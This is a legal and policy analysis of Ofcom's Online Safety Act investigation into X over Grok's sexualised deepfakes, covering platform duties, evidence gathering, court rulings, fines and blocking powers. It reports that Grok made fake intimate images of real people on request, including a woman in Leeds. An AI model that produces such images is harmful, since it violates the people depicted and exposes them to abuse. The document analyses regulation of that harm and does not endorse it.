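Ofcom's list of concerns in January mentioned the privacy duty in section 22 but not the free expression duty. The privacy duty protects users of the service. It covers the woman if she has an X account, but on its wording it does less for someone without one whose photograph a stranger copied from elsewhere. That person would still have the right to report the image under section 20, and she could go to the Information Commissioner's Office, which is investigating under data protection law.

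One wrong decision by the moderator would not be a breach, so Ofcom would want to know whether X's training, staffing or instructions made such mistakes likely, and how often they happened.

### Must X look for illegal content without a report?

Damian Collins disagrees with Ofcom about how much section 10 of the Act requires of a platform when nobody has complained. He chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill and was briefly the minister responsible for it. On 3 November 2026 he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom was misreading its powers. He said Ofcom's written evidence to the committee stated that platforms have no proactive obligation to scan for illegal content, and argued that the Act contains a clear duty to prevent access to it.

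Collins said that Parliament had expected companies to seek out illegal content and act on it without waiting for a complaint, though it had not demanded perfection. He contrasted the British law with Canada's Safe Social Media Act, which expressly states that companies have no obligation to scan proactively. He presumably meant that lawmakers can exclude such a duty in plain words if they want to. That is a fair point in a debate, but a British court would start from the wording of section 10 and would probably give little weight to a recent Canadian law or a former minister's recollection.

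The wording partly supports Collins. X must take proportionate measures to "prevent individuals from encountering" priority illegal content, and a company that acts only on reports prevents very little, because somebody has to see the material before reporting it. Parliament also put removal in a separate subsection, which would make little sense if prevention meant only removal.

This does not mean that every platform has to scan every post. Section 10 requires "measures" but doesn't mention scanning. The Act requires companies to tell users about "any proactive technology" they use to comply, which suggests that some may use none. A separate section sets out when Ofcom can require such technology in a final decision, and Ofcom would hardly need that power if every platform already had to scan. Ofcom therefore seems to have the better argument about scanning, although Collins seems to have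 the better one about prevention in general.

Ofcom's publications suggest that platforms must do more than wait for reports. In *Protecting people online from self-harm content and cyberflashing*, Ofcom summarised the removal duty as taking down priority content quickly when companies "become aware of it", but it also told companies to assess and reduce the risk of offences beforehand. Its *Annex 2 legal framework* describes the aim as services that are "safe by design". When Ofcom opened the Grok case, it listed preventing people from seeing illegal content separately from taking it down. Its position may still be narrower than Collins made it sound, with no general duty to scan but a duty to use particular preventive tools where they are proportionate.

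Critics have long complained that Ofcom is too cautious. 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), a joint civil society briefing, accused it of an "overly narrow legal interpretation" and of setting a low baseline in its codes. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work lay behind the Act's duty of care, told the Lords committee that Ofcom had concentrated on measures Parliament specifically mentioned, such as takedown systems and age checks. Jeremy Wright, another former minister, said at the same hearing that the Act allows Ofcom to do more than it is prepared to do.

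Ofcom is now moving in the direction its critics want. On 16 November it published decisions on *Online Safety - Additional Safety Measures*, recommending that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM. It plans to consult next spring on proactive technology for a broader range of harms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that Ofcom's representatives told the Lords committee they want to go further and force companies to use such technology, which suggests they don't think section 10 is already enough to do this.

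The dispute matters less for Grok than for hate and terrorist posts. Grok made the fake of the woman in Leeds on request and an account on X published it, so X could have prevented it by having Grok refuse the request, without searching millions of users' uploads. Ofcom could therefore find that X failed to take proportionate preventive measures without deciding whether platforms must scan everything their users post. That question would arise again if other people saved and re-uploaded the picture.

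### What changed during the case

Several rules on intimate images took effect after Ofcom opened its investigation. Whether each rule can apply to what happened in early January depends on when it took effect.

| Rule | In force from | Applies to conduct in early January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content risk assessment (section 9) | 16 March 2025 | Yes |
| Other duties on illegal content (sections 10, 20, 21 and 22) | 17 March 2025 | Yes |
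| Offences of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | 6 February 2026 | No |
| Offence of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | 29 June 2026 | No |
| Duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | 29 June 2026 | No |
| Hash matching for intimate images in Ofcom's codes | 30 September 2026 | No |
| Code measures on the 48-hour duty | Not yet; consultation closes 20 January 2027 | No |

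Hash matching recognises images that somebody has already identified as harmful. According to Ofcom, the technology converts each image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and stores the hash in a database. When someone tries to upload the same image or a similar one, the system finds the match. Ofcom recommends a database at least as good as StopNCII, the market leader. The company still has to judge whether a matched image is illegal, so removal is not automatic.

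Ofcom announced the recommendation in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), citing the growth of generative AI as one reason for it. The measure applies to certain providers, which can use equally effective alternatives. Ofcom set up a programme in September to enforce it, described in *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). The programme concentrates on pornography and messaging services, which Ofcom considers especially risky. By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 services and opened two investigations, both into providers of adult sites.

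Hash matching would have done little to stop the first wave of Grok images, because a new fake has no fingerprint in any database until somebody submits it. The woman in Leeds could not have submitted a picture before it existed. Once she had, hash matching would help catch copies when other people tried to upload them. A platform with Grok built into it needs both filters on the image generator and hash matching on uploads, because they solve different problems.

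The 48-hour duty is stricter because it comes from an Act of Parliament, the Crime and Policing Act, which added it to section 10, and not from a code. X must now have proportionate systems designed to take down a reported intimate image "as soon as reasonably practicable", and within 48 hours at the latest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the 48 hours a "longstop", meaning that a company that could reasonably remove the image in two hours should not wait two days. The duty also covers any other content the company identifies as the same or substantially the same.

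Only a particular kind of report starts the clock. The person reporting must:

- declare that the content is an intimate image shared without consent
- declare that they are its subject or are acting for the subject
- declare that the report is in good faith and true to the best of their knowledge
- give contact details and enough information for the company to find the content

A stranger who reports the woman's picture on his own initiative therefore doesn't trigger the deadline, though X still has to deal with his report under its older duties. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that ministers can use regulations to adjust the details of these reports, for instance by requiring particular evidence, but not to change the 48-hour limit.

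The deadline does not apply if the company considers that the image is not an illegal intimate image, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for the subject. This leaves much to the moderator's judgement. If X decided that a picture of the woman in a see-through bikini was not intimate, the deadline would not apply, and she would have to complain through the expedited procedure in the new law. Because the duty concerns X's systems, one removal after 49 hours would not necessarily be a breach.

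The 48-hour limit has been law since 29 June. In its November consultation, Ofcom is seeking views on how its codes should reflect the limit. It proposes easy reporting routes, the expedited process for complaints, and moderation that meets the deadline. X must comply without waiting for the final codes.

The same Act made it a crime to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker or supplier intended the tool for that use. Having taken all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images is a defence. The offence is aimed mainly at "nudification" apps, and it is unclear whether it could cover a general chatbot such as Grok. It is a matter for prosecutors and is not part of Ofcom's investigation. The Act also contains a parallel offence for generators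 of CSAM, but the government's legislation website still marks it as not in force. Ministers also gained a power to extend the illegal content duties to AI services, which matters mainly for the separate Grok app.

None of these changes applies to X's conduct in early January. Parliament can make laws that apply to the past, but it normally has to do so clearly, and here ministers set later starting dates. If the woman in Leeds reported her picture on 5 January and X removed it on 9 January, Ofcom would have to decide whether that was swift enough under the original section 10. Four days might well be too slow, but X would not have breached the 48-hour deadline because it was not yet in force.

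The later rules could still affect the argument. Ofcom noted in May that some companies already used hash matching and that it was effective. This is some evidence of what was possible before the codes recommended it. X could reply that Ofcom would not have needed to add the measure if it had already been an obvious requirement.

Ofcom is investigating whether X "is failing" to comply, as well as whether it failed in January, so in principle it could examine how X has handled reports since the 48-hour duty began on 29 June. The case page cites section 10 as a whole but does not mention the 48-hour deadline.

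## How Ofcom gathered evidence and narrowed the investigation

X holds most of the evidence about its own systems. Researchers could count the Grok account's pictures, but they could not read X's risk assessment or see how its moderators handled reports. Ofcom first asked X for an explanation, then used its legal powers to demand information, and later ran its own tests of the platform. Ofcom has published the dates of these steps but very little of what it learned from them.

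### From questions to binding demands

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to answer. It opened the formal investigation the following Monday, after what Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, describes as an expedited assessment of the available evidence. A week later, Ofcom began sending X legally binding requests for information.

Section 100 of the Act lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work. According to The Legal 500, this includes information that the company does not yet have and would need to produce. If Ofcom asks how long moderators took to review reports of intimate images, X must produce the figure even if it doesn't already measure this. Ofcom can also require certain companies, with at least seven days' notice, to let an authorised person remotely watch their systems and algorithms operate in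 real time. Ofcom has not mentioned using this power in its updates on the Grok case.

Ofcom can fine X for answering its demands for information late, incompletely or inaccurately. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to comply with two such demands. Ofcom can also require X to name a responsible senior manager. If X then commits an information offence, such as knowingly giving false answers, that manager also commits a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the offence.

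Ofcom has not published its questions or X's answers. In October it said only that it had looked at how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X made moderation decisions after a report. It did not mention Grok's filters. The list isn't exhaustive, so this omission may mean nothing, but the list suggests that much of the evidence concerns X's risk assessments and its handling of complaints.

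### What Ofcom has refused to release

Members of the public tried to learn more through freedom of information requests. On 7 January one person asked for Ofcom's records of its contact with X and asked whether X had submitted its risk assessment. Ofcom confirmed in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it held this information, but refused to release it.

Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 bars Ofcom from disclosing what it learns about a particular business through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or a specific legal exception applies. The matching exemption from freedom of information law is absolute, so Ofcom did not have to weigh the public interest in the Grok scandal against X's confidentiality. X could make much of this information public by consenting to its disclosure or publishing its own answers.

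Another person asked for all of Ofcom's records on Grok and X since 1 December. Ofcom (2026) refused because of the cost. About 20 staff in seven areas of its work would each have needed at least an hour to search their files, and the legal limit is 18 hours. Ofcom suggested a narrower request, perhaps for its communications with X. But two days later, on 4 February, it used the secrecy rule to refuse the other person's request for much the same thing.

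The campaign group Clean Up the Internet had already challenged this practice. *David Babbs v The Information Commissioner & Anor* concerned a January 2025 request for information about Ofcom's meetings with X, Meta, Google and TikTok. The group worried that the companies had influenced Ofcom with arguments that outsiders could not scrutinise. A tribunal sided with Ofcom in March 2026, and the group said it intended to appeal, according to Figueiredo (2026) at MLex.

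The 4 February reply explained that companies must carry out a risk assessment but do not have to send it to Ofcom unless Ofcom asks. X could therefore have launched the editing feature on 29 December without Ofcom having seen any assessment of it, and would have broken no rule by not sending one.

### Ofcom's own tests of X and Grok

The "behavioural audit" that Ofcom announced in February gave it evidence that did not depend on X's answers. Ofcom said the audit was for the investigation. Its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as it plans new research, dates the work to February and March 2026. Researchers were to record how X and Grok on X worked, while keeping contact with real users to a minimum. Ofcom has published no results, and did not say in the notice whether its researchers would ask Grok to make images.

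These tests came too late to reproduce the events of early January. X had restricted the Grok account in mid-January, so a refusal in March would be little evidence of what the account did on New Year's Day. Ofcom has to rely on X's records, the surviving posts and the work of outside researchers for January. The tests could still show whether X's changes worked and how hard it was to report an image, which both matter because the investigation also covers X's later conduct.

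Ofcom planned further research on X for the summer and autumn, this time on what accounts registered to children can see. It described this research as separate from the investigation. Its wider tests of how several platforms handle illegal content are also separate.

### The age-check fault and the narrower case

The investigation originally covered children's access to pornography as well as illegal content. X lets adults post pornography. Since 25 July 2025, the Act has required services that allow pornography to use highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. X puts such posts behind an age gate, which should open only for users who have shown they are 18 or over.

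Ofcom found that "under specific conditions", accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography that X had put behind its age gate. Ofcom raised this with X, which changed its systems immediately. Ofcom has not said what the conditions were, how long the fault lasted or whether any children came across it.

It also said that the fault was "not directly related" to the reports about ways of accessing Grok on X that had led to the investigation. The fault, which Ofcom found while investigating Grok, therefore shouldn't count as evidence that X mishandled the Grok images, and fixing it does not address the complaints about them.

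Ofcom said X's changes consistently restrict content "labelled as pornography" for accounts that have not passed an age check, so a pornographic post that neither its author nor X had labelled would presumably still get through. This may be one reason Ofcom is continuing to monitor the age checks.

On 14 October Ofcom stopped pursuing four sets of duties "at this time":

- section 11, on assessing the risks to children
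- section 12, on protecting children from harmful content, including pornography
- section 20(4), on letting people report content that is harmful to children
- section 21(5), on handling complaints about such content

Ofcom made no findings for or against X on any of them, and it may return to them if new information emerges. Its separate research on child accounts could conceivably provide some.

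Sexualised images of children remain part of the narrowed investigation. Child sexual abuse material is illegal whoever sees it, so it falls under the remaining duties, which concern illegal content and include the parts of sections 20 and 21 about reporting it and complaining about it. The four sets of duties that Ofcom has dropped, at least for now, concern what children see, so it is no longer investigating whether children could see pornography on X, including any that Grok made.

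Ofcom said a narrower focus would let it progress the case "in a timely and efficient way". This is a sensible reason, because a provisional notice has to set out evidence for each alleged breach and X is entitled to answer all of it, so fewer allegations should mean a shorter argument. But Ofcom set aside the age checks, the only part of the case where it has publicly described a fault in X's systems. X had a defective age gate for an unknown period and has so far faced no penalty for it. Other companies might conclude that they can wait for Ofcom to find their mistakes before fixing them.

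Ofcom's two October publications also give slightly different impressions of how far the rest of the case has got. In its news statement, Ofcom said it would now determine whether X had complied, based on the evidence it had gathered. On the case page, updated the same day, it said the investigation "continues to gather additional evidence". Both can be true, since Ofcom can fill gaps in its evidence while it decides, but the evidence was not yet complete.

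### The High Court ruling on Ofcom's demands for data

X fought a different set of information demands in court. On 30 October 2026 two High Court judges, Lord Justice Singh and Mrs Justice Collins Rice, rejected challenges by X, Meta and TikTok to notices that Ofcom had issued under section 100. Ofcom wanted figures on:

- total user activity, including by age group
- how much content and how many accounts the platforms had moderated
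- how many users, including children, had been exposed to content that the platforms later acted on
- reports from UK users and what came of them
- appeals against moderation decisions, including how long they took

These notices appear to be separate from the Grok investigation. Ofcom issued them on 10 February and asked for data going back to January 2024, according to Rebel News' *Ofcom need not name a 'specific task' to demand platform data*, which comes from a partisan outlet but is more detailed than most reports on the notices. Ofcom had sent its first binding requests about Grok in January. Meta and TikTok have nothing to do with Grok, and TikTok argued that Ofcom had wanted such a database since at least late 2024, long before the scandal. LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* reports that Ofcom said it needed the data to review its codes of practice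 and measure the risk to users.

The data will cover January 2026, so some of it might be useful in the Grok case. But the deadlines run to March 2027, so Ofcom is unlikely to be waiting for all of it if it wants to make progress this year.

X called the notice the most burdensome information request it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds, The Indian Express reported. X's barrister, Amy Rogers, argued that the company would have to build complex operations to process vast datasets, which it did not need or want for its own business. She said this would take months and that X would face serious civil and criminal consequences if it got it wrong.

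The companies also argued that Ofcom was using its general power to get around the limits on a more specific one. The Act separately lets Ofcom make large platforms publish transparency reports, but those reports cover less information than the notices did, and the reporting system could not have taken effect until June 2026. The judges accepted that a public authority may not use a general power to escape the safeguards on a more specific one, but did not think Ofcom had done so. As Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains, they found that the two powers had different purposes. Transparency reports are for publication, whereas Ofcom wanted this data for its own use and might not be allowed to publish it.

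TikTok alleged that Ofcom had decided in advance and then looked for a legal justification. The judges replied that a regulator may want something strongly, as long as it remains willing to change its mind. Ofcom had consulted the companies before sending the final notices, so it had not closed its mind.

Ofcom also did not need to have a specific task in mind. The judges said that Ofcom could decide what information it requires, and that a court would intervene only if that decision was irrational. They refused permission for a full judicial review on these and several other points because they did not consider the arguments strong enough.

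The companies' best argument was about proportionality, and the judges considered it in full. Section 100 requires a demand to be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information. The judges decided this question for themselves, using the British courts' usual four-part test: whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the benefits justify the burden.

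X and the others lost because their evidence on cost was too weak. They had shown that compliance was expensive, but not how much the notices added to their existing duties under the Act. X might have done better with a breakdown of the extra engineering hours and a comparison with its existing systems. The companies' size did not excuse them either, because a large platform creates more of the risk that Ofcom has to monitor.

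The judges did not decide how to weigh the cumulative effect of repeated demands, or how the penalties for not complying with a notice affect whether it is proportionate. X is better placed than most companies to raise the first point because it has received both the February notice and the Grok requests, and also sends Ofcom quarterly figures on hate and terrorist content. It would still need evidence of the extra cost.

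The ruling mainly removes a possible source of delay in the Grok case. If a court lets Ofcom demand years of data without a specific task in mind, X would struggle to resist a question about a particular feature that Ofcom suspects broke the law.

### Is Ofcom too slow?

In January the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said the public and the victims would "not accept any delay", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. The day after the investigation opened, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026), in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace*, doubted that it would be quick, citing the Act's reliance on risk assessments and the lack of transparency about what happens to them. Almost 11 months later, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice.

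Canada's privacy commissioner and the Dutch court that ruled on Grok's deepfakes both reached conclusions sooner than Ofcom, but they applied different laws. Findings are also easier to publish quickly when they don't have to withstand an appeal against a fine.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into the Act this summer amid broader criticism that Ofcom had not gone far enough in holding companies to account, Research Live's *Lords committee opens investigation into Online Safety Act* reported. Sir Jeremy Wright, who as Culture Secretary had overseen the white paper that led to the Act, gave evidence on 3 November. He thought that Ofcom could use the law more effectively than it does, according to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that the witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct.

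Wright was answering a question about children rather than Grok. Ofcom had just reported no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began. He accepted that this might not be a failure, since new harms keep appearing and a regulator can work hard just to stop things getting worse. He also admitted "parental responsibility" for the Act, which gives him an obvious reason to blame its enforcement rather than its drafting. Lorna Woods shared some of his frustration but told the same hearing that enforcement was only really beginning and that it was still hard to judge the system.

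Ofcom's main defence is that its decisions have to last. In February it said that investigations of this kind typically take months and that a fair process would make its final decisions "stick". Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, addressed the perception that Ofcom was "slow or legalistic" when he appeared before MPs on 20 October, six days after Ofcom narrowed the investigation. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said that Ofcom had spent much of its time writing codes, which it had to do before it could measure companies against them. He promised to push for more, but said he would not take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases".

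He has reason to be cautious. X, Meta and TikTok have shown they will go to court even over a request for data, and Cheshire said Meta had sued Ofcom three times. In January Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor, and a US State Department official compared a possible ban on X to Russian policy. If Ofcom issued a weak decision against X and a court overturned it, the victims would be no better off and other platforms would notice. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also points out that Ofcom has had to build a new system from scratch while the technology changes.

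But the October judgment weakens the case for caution a little. The companies sent a large team of lawyers, yet the judges considered most of their arguments too weak for a full hearing and stressed that Parliament had intended an ambitious scheme. The ruling was about gathering information, where Ofcom has wide discretion, so it does not show that judges would be as accommodating about a finding of breach.

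Cheshire also told MPs why the work was hard. He said Ofcom had not known what Grok had actually done "with nudification" until it investigated, because "it just appeared". This is a fair reason for an investigation to take time, but an uncomfortable one for a regulator to give when the system relies on companies assessing risks before they launch new features. Requests for Grok to undress people had been growing for months by then, and Ofcom could have demanded X's assessment at any point.

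Ofcom prefers to be judged on whether companies change their behaviour. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that Ofcom had opened 41 investigations under the Act and closed more than half, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. Of the nine services whose fines remained unpaid, two had introduced proper age checks and four had blocked UK users. By this measure the age-gate episode was a success, because X fixed the fault without waiting for a finding.

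By the same standard, the rest of the Grok case looks less urgent, since most of the abuse on the public account had stopped by mid-January. But a formal decision would clarify for other companies what they must do before they launch a similar feature, which X's fixes cannot do. Ofcom already needs that precedent, because on 6 October it opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it. That case raises much the same legal question as Grok's editing button.

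Ofcom could perhaps have answered that question sooner by taking the risk assessment first. It can issue a provisional notice about a single duty, and a few dated documents should show whether X assessed the editing feature before 29 December. If X had no assessment, Ofcom would have had a fairly simple case by the spring and could have left the harder questions about moderation for later. If X did have one, Ofcom would have had to show it was inadequate, which takes much longer. Splitting the case would also have meant two rounds of argument with X's lawyers. Ofcom has not explained why it kept the duties together, and its secrecy rules make it hard for outsiders to tell whether this was good judgement or excessive caution.

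## What Ofcom can decide, and what it can impose

Ofcom cannot fine X, or order it to change anything, until it has sent X a provisional notice of contravention and considered the reply. Ofcom had not announced such a notice by 2 December, so most of the formal procedure is still to come.

### From provisional notice to final decision

To issue a notice, Ofcom needs "reasonable grounds for believing" that X has failed, or is failing, to comply with one of its duties. Section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the notice to name the duty and explain Ofcom's reasons. If Ofcom wants to fine X, it has to propose an amount at this stage. According to Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024), the final fine cannot exceed that amount unless Ofcom later makes another company in X's group share liability for it.

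The public may not learn the size of the proposed fine. Ofcom does not publish provisional notices, and the summary it posts on its website typically covers the alleged breaches but not the amount.

Ofcom would send X the evidence against it, and X would typically have at least 20 working days to reply in writing. Ofcom would then normally offer a hearing, 10 to 20 working days after that deadline, chaired by whoever will make the final decision. The process can take longer in complex cases and less time in urgent ones. In February Ofcom gave 4chan only 10 working days to answer a provisional notice, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines Kick, threatens 4chan as OSA enforcement steadily dials up*.

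If new evidence then changed the case materially, Ofcom would have to withdraw the notice and either issue another or close the investigation. Ofcom therefore has good reason to finish gathering evidence before issuing a notice. It had not finished in October.

Ofcom's final ruling under the Act is called a confirmation decision. To issue one, Ofcom must be "satisfied" that X broke a duty, which is a firmer conclusion than having reasonable grounds to believe it. Two pornography cases give some idea of how long it takes to get from a provisional notice to a fine. Ofcom sent a provisional notice to the site Fapello on 13 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued provisional notice of contravention to Fapello*, and had fined it by early July. It sent Youngtek Solutions, which runs four adult sites, a notice in February and fined it in May. Both cases were much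 simpler than X's, so even if X received a notice before Christmas, a final decision before spring 2027 would be quick.

In that decision Ofcom could fine X, order it to take particular steps, do both, or only record the breach. For example, it might tell X to redo its risk assessment or to check pictures before the Grok account posts them. It could also require software that looks for illegal images in public posts, but not in private messages. Any steps must concern how X operates in the UK or affects UK users.

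Section 134 deals with risk assessments that miss something serious. If X never identified the danger of Grok digitally undressing people, and still has not dealt with it effectively, Ofcom could treat X as if its assessment had identified it. X would then have to take measures against the danger by a set date, without waiting for a new assessment. This removes much of the advantage a company might gain by overlooking a risk.

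If X ignored the required steps, Ofcom could impose further fines, including a daily fine. Where Ofcom has designated a step as necessary to deal with child sexual abuse material, ignoring it without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A company officer who consented to the offence, or whose neglect caused it, can also be guilty.

X could appeal under section 168. Once any appeal was over, Ofcom could make X tell its UK users about the breach.

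### How the case could end without a finding

Ofcom can close the case before issuing a notice if the evidence does not give it reasonable grounds to issue one. It can also close the case after issuing one, if X's reply or new evidence changes its view. Under its guidance, Ofcom may also close a case after a company gives assurances about what it will do. None of these outcomes would be a ruling that X had complied with the law.

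Section 149 lets Ofcom publish its reasons for any provisional notice to X, even if it never makes a final decision.

Settlement, by contrast, would require X to admit a breach. In return, Ofcom would shorten the procedure and reduce the fine. X could not bargain over which breaches to admit or the size of the fine before the discount. X has mostly blamed its users for the Grok images, so it seems unlikely to settle, though a large enough proposed fine might change its mind.

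### The maximum fine

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with qualifying revenue above £180 million.

| Qualifying worldwide revenue | 10% of revenue | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | £10 million | £18 million |
| £180 million | £18 million | £18 million |
| £500 million | £50 million | £50 million |

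The fixed sum can be harsh on smaller companies. A company with £100 million in revenue could in theory be fined 18% of it.

The 10% is a maximum, though newspapers often quote it as the likely penalty. Ofcom sets the actual amount under its published penalty guidelines, taking into account how serious the breach was, the harm it caused and how quickly the company ended it. X's restrictions in mid-January should therefore count in its favour, though any harm to children would count against it.

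Ofcom has not published X's qualifying revenue, but it may well know it. It recently worked out the big companies' qualifying revenue to charge them fees, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the Lords committee.

### Whose revenue counts

If Ofcom fines only XIUC, the legal provider of X, the maximum depends on XIUC's own qualifying revenue. But Ofcom can make related companies jointly liable, and the 10% then applies to the qualifying revenue of the whole group. For a provider with £500 million of qualifying revenue in a group with £10 billion, joint liability would raise the maximum from £50 million to £1 billion.

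Parent companies are the easiest to include, because they generally control the provider. SpaceX could reasonably argue that it isn't responsible for the January failures, because it did not own X until it bought xAI on 2 February. That argument would not affect the size of the fine, because the calculation covers every company in the group when Ofcom issues its decision.

A sister company can be jointly liable only if its own acts contributed to the breach. One example Ofcom gives is a company that provided a "service, system or tool" used in connection with the platform, a description that fits Grok fairly well. SpaceXAI could therefore be liable for what Grok did on X, even though Ofcom says it cannot investigate illegal images made in the separate Grok app. It is unclear whether SpaceXAI is still a separate legal entity, because Musk said in May that xAI would cease to be one. If it is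 now part of SpaceX, Ofcom would have to apply the test for parent companies.

Ofcom can also pursue an individual who controls the provider, which in principle might include Musk.

The case page names only XIUC, and Ofcom has not said that it is considering anyone else. Ofcom usually involves related companies as early as it can, and it must let them argue against joint liability before it decides. But it might have good reason to include SpaceX. The guidance mentions cases where the provider's own revenue is too small for an adequate fine, or where a parent is better placed to make sure the provider takes the required steps.

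### Meta's challenge to the revenue rules

Meta is asking the High Court to limit the revenue Ofcom can count when it calculates the maximum fine and the annual fees that pay for its online safety work (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*). The hearing lasted a day and a half and ended on 14 October, the same day Ofcom published its update on X.

Meta argues that Ofcom read its powers too broadly when it defined qualifying worldwide revenue, and that fees and fines should reflect the regulated services in the countries where they operate. It also objects to how Ofcom calculates fines when several services with the same owner are jointly liable. Meta told the court that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude", according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*.

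Meta complains that a handful of companies will cover most of Ofcom's costs through fees. The fee rules apply to companies with revenue above £250 million a year, according to Infobae's *Meta, TikTok y X perdieron en un tribunal de Londres su pelea* (2026).

Ofcom replied that it had followed a plain reading of the law and "struck a careful balance". It also pointed out that the rules set the maximum fine, not the actual one. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Meta, because a higher maximum gives Ofcom more leverage even if it never fines anyone that much.

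The Act includes the word "worldwide", so Meta seems unlikely to win a calculation based only on UK revenue. Alexandros Antoniou, a media law lecturer cited by Stanciuc, also thinks Meta's broadest argument would be hard to sustain. Meta may have a better chance on the narrower issue of joint liability.

The judgment was still pending on 30 October, when X, Meta and TikTok lost their separate case about data, and Infobae found no announced date for it. The Indian Express called it potentially the more significant of the two rulings. If Meta won outright, the maximum fine for X could fall sharply. For example, a company with £500 million of worldwide revenue, £50 million of it from the UK, currently faces a maximum of £50 million. Ten per cent of its UK revenue would be £5 million, so its maximum would fall to £18 million, which the Act allows regardless of revenue. A win for Meta on joint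 liability alone would matter mainly if Ofcom tried to include SpaceX.

### The fines so far

The fines Ofcom has issued so far are much smaller. By 6 October it had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling just over £7 million, Griffiths told the committee. That is less than half of the £18 million Ofcom could fine a single small company.

In December 2025 Ofcom fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million, the first seven-figure fine under the Act. In February it fined another pornography company, 8579 LLC, £1.35 million, then the largest such fine, according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom fines porn firm £1.35 million and orders stronger age verification*. In September Ofcom (2026) announced a £700,000 fine on a provider that Mondaq identifies as Xgroovy.

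| Provider | Date of fine | For lacking proper age checks | For failing to answer an information request properly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group | December 2025 | £1 million | Not included here | Eastern Eye |
| Kick Online Entertainment | February 2026 | £800,000 | £30,000 | Biometric Update |
| 8579 LLC | February 2026 | £1.35 million | £50,000 | Ofcom |
| Youngtek Solutions | May 2026 | £500,000 | £100,000 | Ofcom |
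| Fapello | By early July 2026 | £600,000 | £30,000 | Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* |
| Xgroovy | September 2026 | £700,000 | £30,000 | Mondaq |

These cases give very little indication of how large a fine on X would be. None of them involved a major social network, and X's revenue could allow a far higher maximum. The cases were also easier to prove, because a pornography site either has effective age checks or it doesn't. In a case against X, Ofcom would have to show that the company's risk assessment or moderation systems were inadequate.

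They are more informative about whether X could avoid a fine by pointing to its improvements. Fapello blocked UK users in January, but Ofcom still fined it for the months before 26 November 2025. Youngtek and Kick had both introduced age checks by the time Ofcom announced their fines. If X broke the law in early January, its later restrictions on Grok would probably reduce any fine but not rule one out.

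Ofcom has also accused other services of breaching the duties at issue in X's case. Its provisional notice to 4chan alleged breaches of sections 9 and 10, on risk assessment and illegal content. In March it provisionally found that a suicide forum had failed to carry out a proper risk assessment, prevent people from encountering illegal content and take it down swiftly, according to SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act* (2026). These cases are legally closer to X's than the pornography fines are, but a forum whose main subject is suicide is much easier to act against than a general platform with one dangerous feature.

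Ofcom's poor record of collecting fines may not apply to X either. Only two providers had paid by October, with fines totalling £135,000. Most of the others are small foreign companies, some of which have structured themselves to avoid enforcement. Griffiths thinks larger firms are more likely to pay, and to have UK assets that Ofcom could pursue through the courts if they did not.

### Cutting off payments or blocking X

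Ofcom cannot block X on its own. It would have to ask a court, usually the High Court in England, for what it calls business disruption measures, which are orders against other companies that X depends on. A service restriction order could make payment firms or advertising networks stop serving X, or make search engines stop showing it. An access restriction order could make broadband companies block X or app stores withdraw its app.

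For either kind of order, the court must normally be satisfied that X has broken an enforceable duty and is still breaking it. In addition, at least one of these must apply:

- X has failed to take the steps required by a final decision.
- X has not paid a fine, in a case where the decision required no steps.
- X would be likely to disobey a final decision if Ofcom issued one.
- The circumstances or the risk of harm justify going to court without waiting for the usual procedure.

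The order must also be appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. The court must consider the rights of X, its UK users and the companies that would have to carry out the order. A blocking order is harder to obtain because the court must find that cutting off payments or advertising has failed to prevent significant harm, or would be unlikely to.

Ofcom can seek an interim order in urgent cases. To get one, it has to show that X is likely to be breaking the law and that the danger is too serious to wait for proof. According to Griffiths, this takes about as much evidence in practice as a full order, which makes interim orders less useful when a case is urgent.

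In its February update, Ofcom called blocking a significant intervention that it was unlikely to seek "routinely", because of the effect on freedom of expression. X carries news, politics and ordinary conversation, nearly all of it lawful, and a block would cut UK users off from everything on the service. The Act allows an order covering only part of a service, which might suit a problem with Grok, but it is unclear how a broadband company would block Grok and leave the rest of X working.

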